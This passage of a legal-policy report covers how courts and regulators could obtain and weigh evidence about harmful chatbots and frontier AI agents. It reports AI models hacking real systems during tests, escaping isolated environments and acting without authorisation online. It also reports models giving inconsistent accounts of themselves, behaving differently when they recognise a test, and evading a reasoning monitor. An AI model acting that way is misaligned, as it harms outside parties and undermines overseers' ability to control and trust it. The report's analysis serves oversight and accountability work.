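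The privacy objection is also stronger in these cases, because removing a name from a conversation about an illness or a marriage may not stop a friend from recognising the writer. A judge could reasonably order a smaller sample of conversations that meet criteria both sides have agreed on, and let only named experts read it. The plaintiffs would also need to check a random set of the other conversations for relevant ones that the criteria missed.

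A court can move much faster when the records concern a single user. On 9 April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### Running the conversation again

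An expert who wants to know why ChatGPT gave a harmful reply might send the same messages again, but the new reply will almost certainly be different. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually by making a weighted random choice among likely candidates. If each word of a 200-word reply had an 80 per cent chance of coming up again, the chance of getting the whole reply again would be 0.8 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion billion. Turning off the random choice does not fully solve this, because servers group and round their calculations in slightly different ways, which can change one word and then everything after it.

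The visible messages are also only part of what the model received. The company adds hidden instructions and may change them without notice. The memory feature that the families complain about can feed in details from months earlier. Separate filters may block or redirect some replies. If the company has since updated or retired the model, the expert may be testing a system quite different from the one the user had.

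Fortunately, the expert does not need to reproduce the exact words. It is enough to measure how often the same model, given the same conversation, produces a reply of the same harmful kind. Suppose an expert runs the conversation 1,000 times up to the user's last message. With the memory feature on, 80 of the replies encourage self-harm, and with it off, 20 do. Then

(80 − 20) / 80 = 75 per cent.

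At least three-quarters of the harmful replies would not have occurred without the feature. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so this would be good evidence that the feature caused the reply in question.

Failing to reproduce a harmful reply proves much less than reproducing one. If one reply in 100 is harmful, an expert who runs the conversation 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Much lower rates also matter because so many people use the product. The families' petition cites OpenAI's figure of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. A harmful reply that reached one user in a million each week would reach about 700 people.

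Replays also become less informative as a conversation gets longer. The expert can test the model's next reply, but if that reply had been different, the user would probably have written something else. Many of the families describe changes over months, and nobody can rerun those months with a safer chatbot to see what the person would have done. An expert could use another program to play the user, but the court would then have to decide whether to trust that program too.

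A company could preserve most of what such tests need by keeping a working copy of each model it released, with the hidden instructions, filters and settings in use at the time, and the memory stored for any user whose case leads to a claim. The company could run the model on its own machines while the expert chose the inputs, much as Anderson's lawyers could use a computer running TrueAllele. The expert would then not need to take the model away. A stored model also raises fewer privacy concerns than a permanent archive of everyone's conversations.

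Companies normally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but by then the evidence may be gone. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and sued six months after he died. A company could replace a model several times in that period without knowing that anyone had been harmed. Requiring companies to keep every widely released version for a fixed number of years would solve this problem. Storing the models would cost little compared with training them, although maintaining the old software and hardware needed to run them would take some work.

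### Settlements, secrecy and delay

Even well-preserved evidence may never become public. The settlements with Character.AI ended five cases before any court ruled on what the company's records showed. The families may have had good reasons to settle, including money and an end to the litigation. But the next family to sue has no findings to rely on and may have to request the same documents.

Protective orders can have a similar effect. They make judges more willing to order disclosure, but usually bar lawyers from using in other cases what they learn, unless a court permits it. This was true of TrueAllele's code in Anderson's case. Coordination should help in California, because the plaintiffs in all 33 cases can work from one set of documents. It will help less if OpenAI settles with the families one at a time.

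Some users may never get to court because companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Arbitration usually leaves no public record, and arbitrators tend to allow much less discovery than courts do. Garcia disclaimed any contract her son had made, an option the law generally gives minors but not adults.

Cost is a further barrier. The families' lawyers expect terabytes of data and many witnesses and experts. The New York Times can pay for that over several years, but most bereaved parents depend on lawyers who will work for a share of any award. Those lawyers have to choose cases with strong evidence in the logs and large potential damages, so courts may never examine milder harm that affects many people.

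State governments have fewer of these problems. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that the company falsely presented its products as safe, especially to parents. To prove that, they can compare its public statements with its internal tests and warnings, and may not have to show that a particular reply caused a particular death. They can still settle before trial, as states did in August in their dispute with Meta over teenagers and social media.

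The delay is harder to fix. Character.AI launched in 2022, and the case over Sewell Setzer's death ended more than three years later without a finding on whether the app was defective. The newspapers sued OpenAI in 2023 and were still fighting over logs in 2026. If a jury eventually finds that GPT-4o was defective, its users will already have been exposed to its risks. The verdict could still push companies to change newer models that share the fault, but somebody would have to test the models to find out which ones do.

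## Frontier AI agents: test results as evidence and who bears the burden of proof

In 2026, several tests of whether AI models are dangerous caused damage themselves. They involved frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model taking part in a hacking exercise broke into real systems belonging to someone else. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the model connected.

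Other tests went wrong in different ways. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The model's internet access in that test was intentional, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

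### What a court would need to decide fault

An organisation whose systems a model entered could sue for negligence, but it would have to show whose carelessness caused its loss. An outside partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four cases, so a court would need the contract, the network settings and the messages between the two companies to divide the blame. A plaintiff would quote Anthropic's description of the first three incidents, reported by TechSpot, as a "failure of operational security".

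The victim has server logs, which may show the break-in but not what led to it. The developer has the model and the transcripts, which are the full record of what the model wrote and did. Even with these, the developer can overlook an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models had internet access. It found a fourth incident only after gathering more transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. That search found nothing else as serious, but a court might want an outsider to check a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

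The transcripts include the model's reasoning, the text it writes before acting, which a judge might mistake for a candid record of its thinking. In July, Anthropic relied on this text to suggest that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own words. Its researchers had rerun the most serious case from several points, after editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

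The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, which is about as close as one can get to cross-examination. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A court should therefore give more weight to the reruns than to the model's account of itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether the company should have foreseen the danger. Anthropic had published reports of milder recklessness in earlier models, but says it saw no sign of anything this severe in its audits before release.

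Much of this evidence is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A company that expects its own investigations to be used as evidence in court may investigate less, much as the Post Office put off a review of Horizon.

### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones.

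Opacity usually hurts the person suing, but here the plaintiffs use it to support their case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the systems "black boxes" and argues that companies cannot protect the public from something they do not understand. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, replies that incomplete understanding does not mean a lack of control. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines even though nobody can predict everything about them.

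The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
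- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community. The hacking claim looks strongest because hacking is already illegal. But hacking laws usually require someone to have meant to gain access, and Anthropic thought its tests were sealed off.

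### Who may sue, and over what harm

Plaintiffs must first establish standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed a lawyer's attempt to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrated better safety measures. He described harms that "could" or "may" happen, and they threatened him no more than any other resident. The court also saw no reason to think an order against OpenAI would help, because other companies could still offer similar systems. It let him rewrite most of his claims, and OpenAI made the same objections to the new version, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

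The nonprofits have a better chance in a California state court. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the loss can be small. Evans (2023), in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.*, wrote for the state supreme court that a doctors' association could qualify by diverting staff time, which it estimated at 200 to 250 hours, to respond to an insurer's policy. The work had to serve the association's existing mission and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. The court added that the statute, unlike federal law, does not require a plaintiff to show that the order it seeks would probably cure the harm.

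EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. If the fund's records support that, it may well have standing.

That would get the plaintiffs into court, but it wouldn't prove their case. *Hunt* quotes a federal judge in California who dismissed an earlier suit over AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an online essay, argues that US law more readily stops people from repeating something that has already killed someone than it acts on speculation about what might.

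The 2026 incidents help the plaintiffs answer this objection because they have already happened, but they may not justify the freeze that the plaintiffs want. Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation proved. If the violation is hacking during badly sealed tests, a judge could order companies to seal the tests properly and have someone check them. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs would have to connect those break-ins to the much larger disasters they fear from future models.

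The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words as evidence of the risk of those disasters. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites a financial filing in which Anthropic said the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A party's own statements are generally admissible against it, and the filing supports the argument that compensation afterwards would be no use. But the 25 per cent figure is Amodei's opinion about AI in general, not a measured error rate for any company's model, and it does not show how much a freeze on five companies would reduce the risk.

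Judges have faced a request of this kind before. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth, and they lost. In a thesis that examines the case, Arvidsson (2023) lists unintelligible science and a lack of disinterested experts among the obstacles to judicial review. Disinterested experts are also scarce in the AI suit, since many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the defendants.

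Even a judge who wanted to order a freeze would find it hard to enforce. A new model may be better at biology and worse at writing than the old one, and somebody would have to decide whether it is "more capable". The court would need agreed tests, and an outsider to run them on models that the companies had not released. Bot Mutiny also notes a separate lawsuit making the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

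State governments do not have to show that they lost money. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. The eight states that sued in October want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models share human values. California's attorney general sued in November over what the state calls deceptive safety claims and risks to the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

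After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may have contributed to the pause, though the company was also under pressure over the July incident.

### What a regulator can do that a court cannot

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. The Commission had already asked both companies for information about the incidents. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission sent the two companies formal demands for documents in October, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios.

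A court has to wait for someone with standing to sue, and then mostly sees what the two sides ask for and can afford to examine. The European Commission can act without a lawsuit, so it can examine a model that has not yet hurt anyone, and its staff do this work repeatedly. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

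Its powers may not reach these incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the incidents. Anthropic's four cases all took place in tests of a kind it regularly runs before releasing a model, which supports that argument. That would be odd, because the exemption would then protect the tests in which models run without the safeguards customers get.

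People who sue later might be able to cite a finding by the Commission, or at least learn from it which documents exist. The Commission cannot award them compensation, so they would still have to bring their own cases.

### Whether tests can replace inspection

Courts have often accepted validation studies of DNA software in place of its source code. The same approach seems attractive for frontier models, since a judge would learn even less from reading billions of numerical weights than from reading code. Validation studies assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. A DNA program cannot distinguish a laboratory's practice mixture from a swab taken from a gun, but the assumption is weaker for models that can detect signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute discusses this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

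Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it simulated its most serious incident. The model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. A victim's lawyer could use the 30 per cent figure to argue that the fault remains, and the company could answer that the models had correctly recognised the simulation.

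Rare failures are hard to rule out even if tests resemble real use perfectly. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without causing harm. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is about

3 / *n*,

because an agent that failed at that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 1,000 harmful incidents daily. A company would need about three billion clean tests to show that the agent probably causes no more than one incident every 1,000 days.

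Tests are more useful for narrow questions about a particular incident. Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and another safeguard would have blocked two. This is decent evidence that a safer set-up was available. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst case, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Only someone with the models and the original transcripts could have run these checks, so testing still depends on a kind of inspection.

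### An outside review of a developer's safety case

A developer may respond to a lawsuit with a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low as of July. METR assessed that argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

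METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A court that read only the two conclusions would see that they agreed, and might overlook that METR did not think the report had established Anthropic's conclusion.

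Redactions make this worse. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judge who relied on the published report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. A company can have good reasons to redact, because details of how a monitor fails might help someone evade it. A protective order would deal with most of that danger while letting the judge and the other side's expert read the examples.

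The review also shows why the burden of proof matters so much for frontier models, because the same evidence could count against either side. METR's best guess would count against plaintiffs who had to prove that a model was probably misaligned, while METR's criticism would count against a company that had to prove it had ruled misalignment out.

The "more likely than not" standard of proof suits a dispute about who caused a past accident, but not a 5 per cent chance of a disaster. A judge considering an injunction can weigh the size of the possible harm, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the company is breaking some law. The eight states' proposed order would avoid much of this difficulty by making OpenAI prove alignment before it builds a self-improving model. Given METR's view of the current evidence, such an order might amount to a ban for some time.

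### Evaluators as witnesses

METR and a few similar organisations now know more about the leading companies' models than almost any other outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

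METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the hacking incidents covers transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks. Few experts hired for a lawsuit would get that much access from a company without a long discovery dispute.

These evaluators would make useful witnesses about what they saw. In US civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45 gives experts whom neither side hired some protection from subpoenas, but only if the information does not concern specific events in dispute and comes from a study no party requested. An investigation of particular break-ins under an agreement with the developer would probably fall outside that protection. A confidentiality clause would not normally defeat a subpoena either, though the judge might limit who could hear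 the answers.

Evaluators are less suitable as neutral experts appointed by the court. An evaluator needs the company's permission to come back next year, and a plaintiff could reasonably worry that this would soften its testimony. The company might worry that anything it shows an evaluator will end up in front of a jury, and so show less. The public would then lose some of the outside checking that happens without any lawsuit.

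A judge could avoid most of these problems by appointing a different expert and ordering the company to give that expert similar access. The new expert could use the evaluator's published report to decide where to look. METR's remark about the withheld examples, for instance, could be turned into a discovery request with little change. Someone would still have to pay the expert, and there are few candidates.

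### The EU's new rules on proof

The EU has already shifted part of the burden of proof away from people injured by defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and AI systems count as software. Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless an update changes them substantially.

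The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence from the claimant in the same way.

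The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose what the court ordered. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite any disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is at least likely. The directive's preamble gives the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

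Suppose Marta buys an AI agent to tidy her home computer. She asks it to delete duplicate photographs, and by the next morning a folder of family videos has disappeared. Recovering them costs her €3,000. The company that sold her the agent blames a faulty disk.

| | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a product? | Disputed for software | Yes |
| Can Marta get the agent's logs? | Depends on national procedure | Yes, once her claim is plausible |
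| The company withholds the logs | She may be unable to prove a defect | The court presumes a defect |
| The logs do not explain the deletion | She probably loses | The court presumes what she has shown to be likely, if full proof is excessively difficult |

Under the old rules, Marta would probably not sue, since hiring an expert could cost more than the videos are worth. The new rules let her start a case with her request to the agent, the missing folder and a few complaints from other customers.

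Suppose the company then discloses its internal tests. The agent wrongly deleted a whole folder in 2 of every 1,000 clean-up jobs, while a disk like hers loses a folder on a given night about once in 50,000. The agent is then the likelier cause by a factor of

0.002 / 0.00002 = 100.

Nobody has explained why the agent deletes folders, but Marta has shown that a defect probably caused her loss. The company could still win by producing a log showing that the agent never opened that folder. The test results help Marta here, even though they would be too limited to prove the product safe.

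Industry groups object that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. They argue that almost any claim about machine learning could count as excessively difficult to prove, so companies might settle weak claims or keep products out of Europe. Companies also fear that claimants will use disclosure to look for trade secrets.

The objection has some force, because the directive does not define "excessive" or "likely", and courts in 27 countries may read the words differently. But Marta still has to show that her explanation is likely, not just that the agent is complicated, and the company has the records and the chance to rebut it. A company that keeps good logs also benefits from the rule, whereas Horizon's users had to disprove its figures with records they did not have. The change is bigger in countries such as Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced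 of a fact, not just find it more likely than not.

A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, since a developer might argue that it covers most of its model's unexpected behaviour. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests, or an outside evaluator's report, had already found milder forms of the same behaviour.

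The directive would not help most of the organisations whose systems the models entered in 2026. It compensates only individuals, and not for property or data used for work. It also covers products on the market, while Anthropic's incidents happened in testing. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It included disclosure rules for high-risk AI and a presumed causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business whose server an agent breaks into therefore has to rely on national law, and in most cases prove that the developer or the tester was careless.
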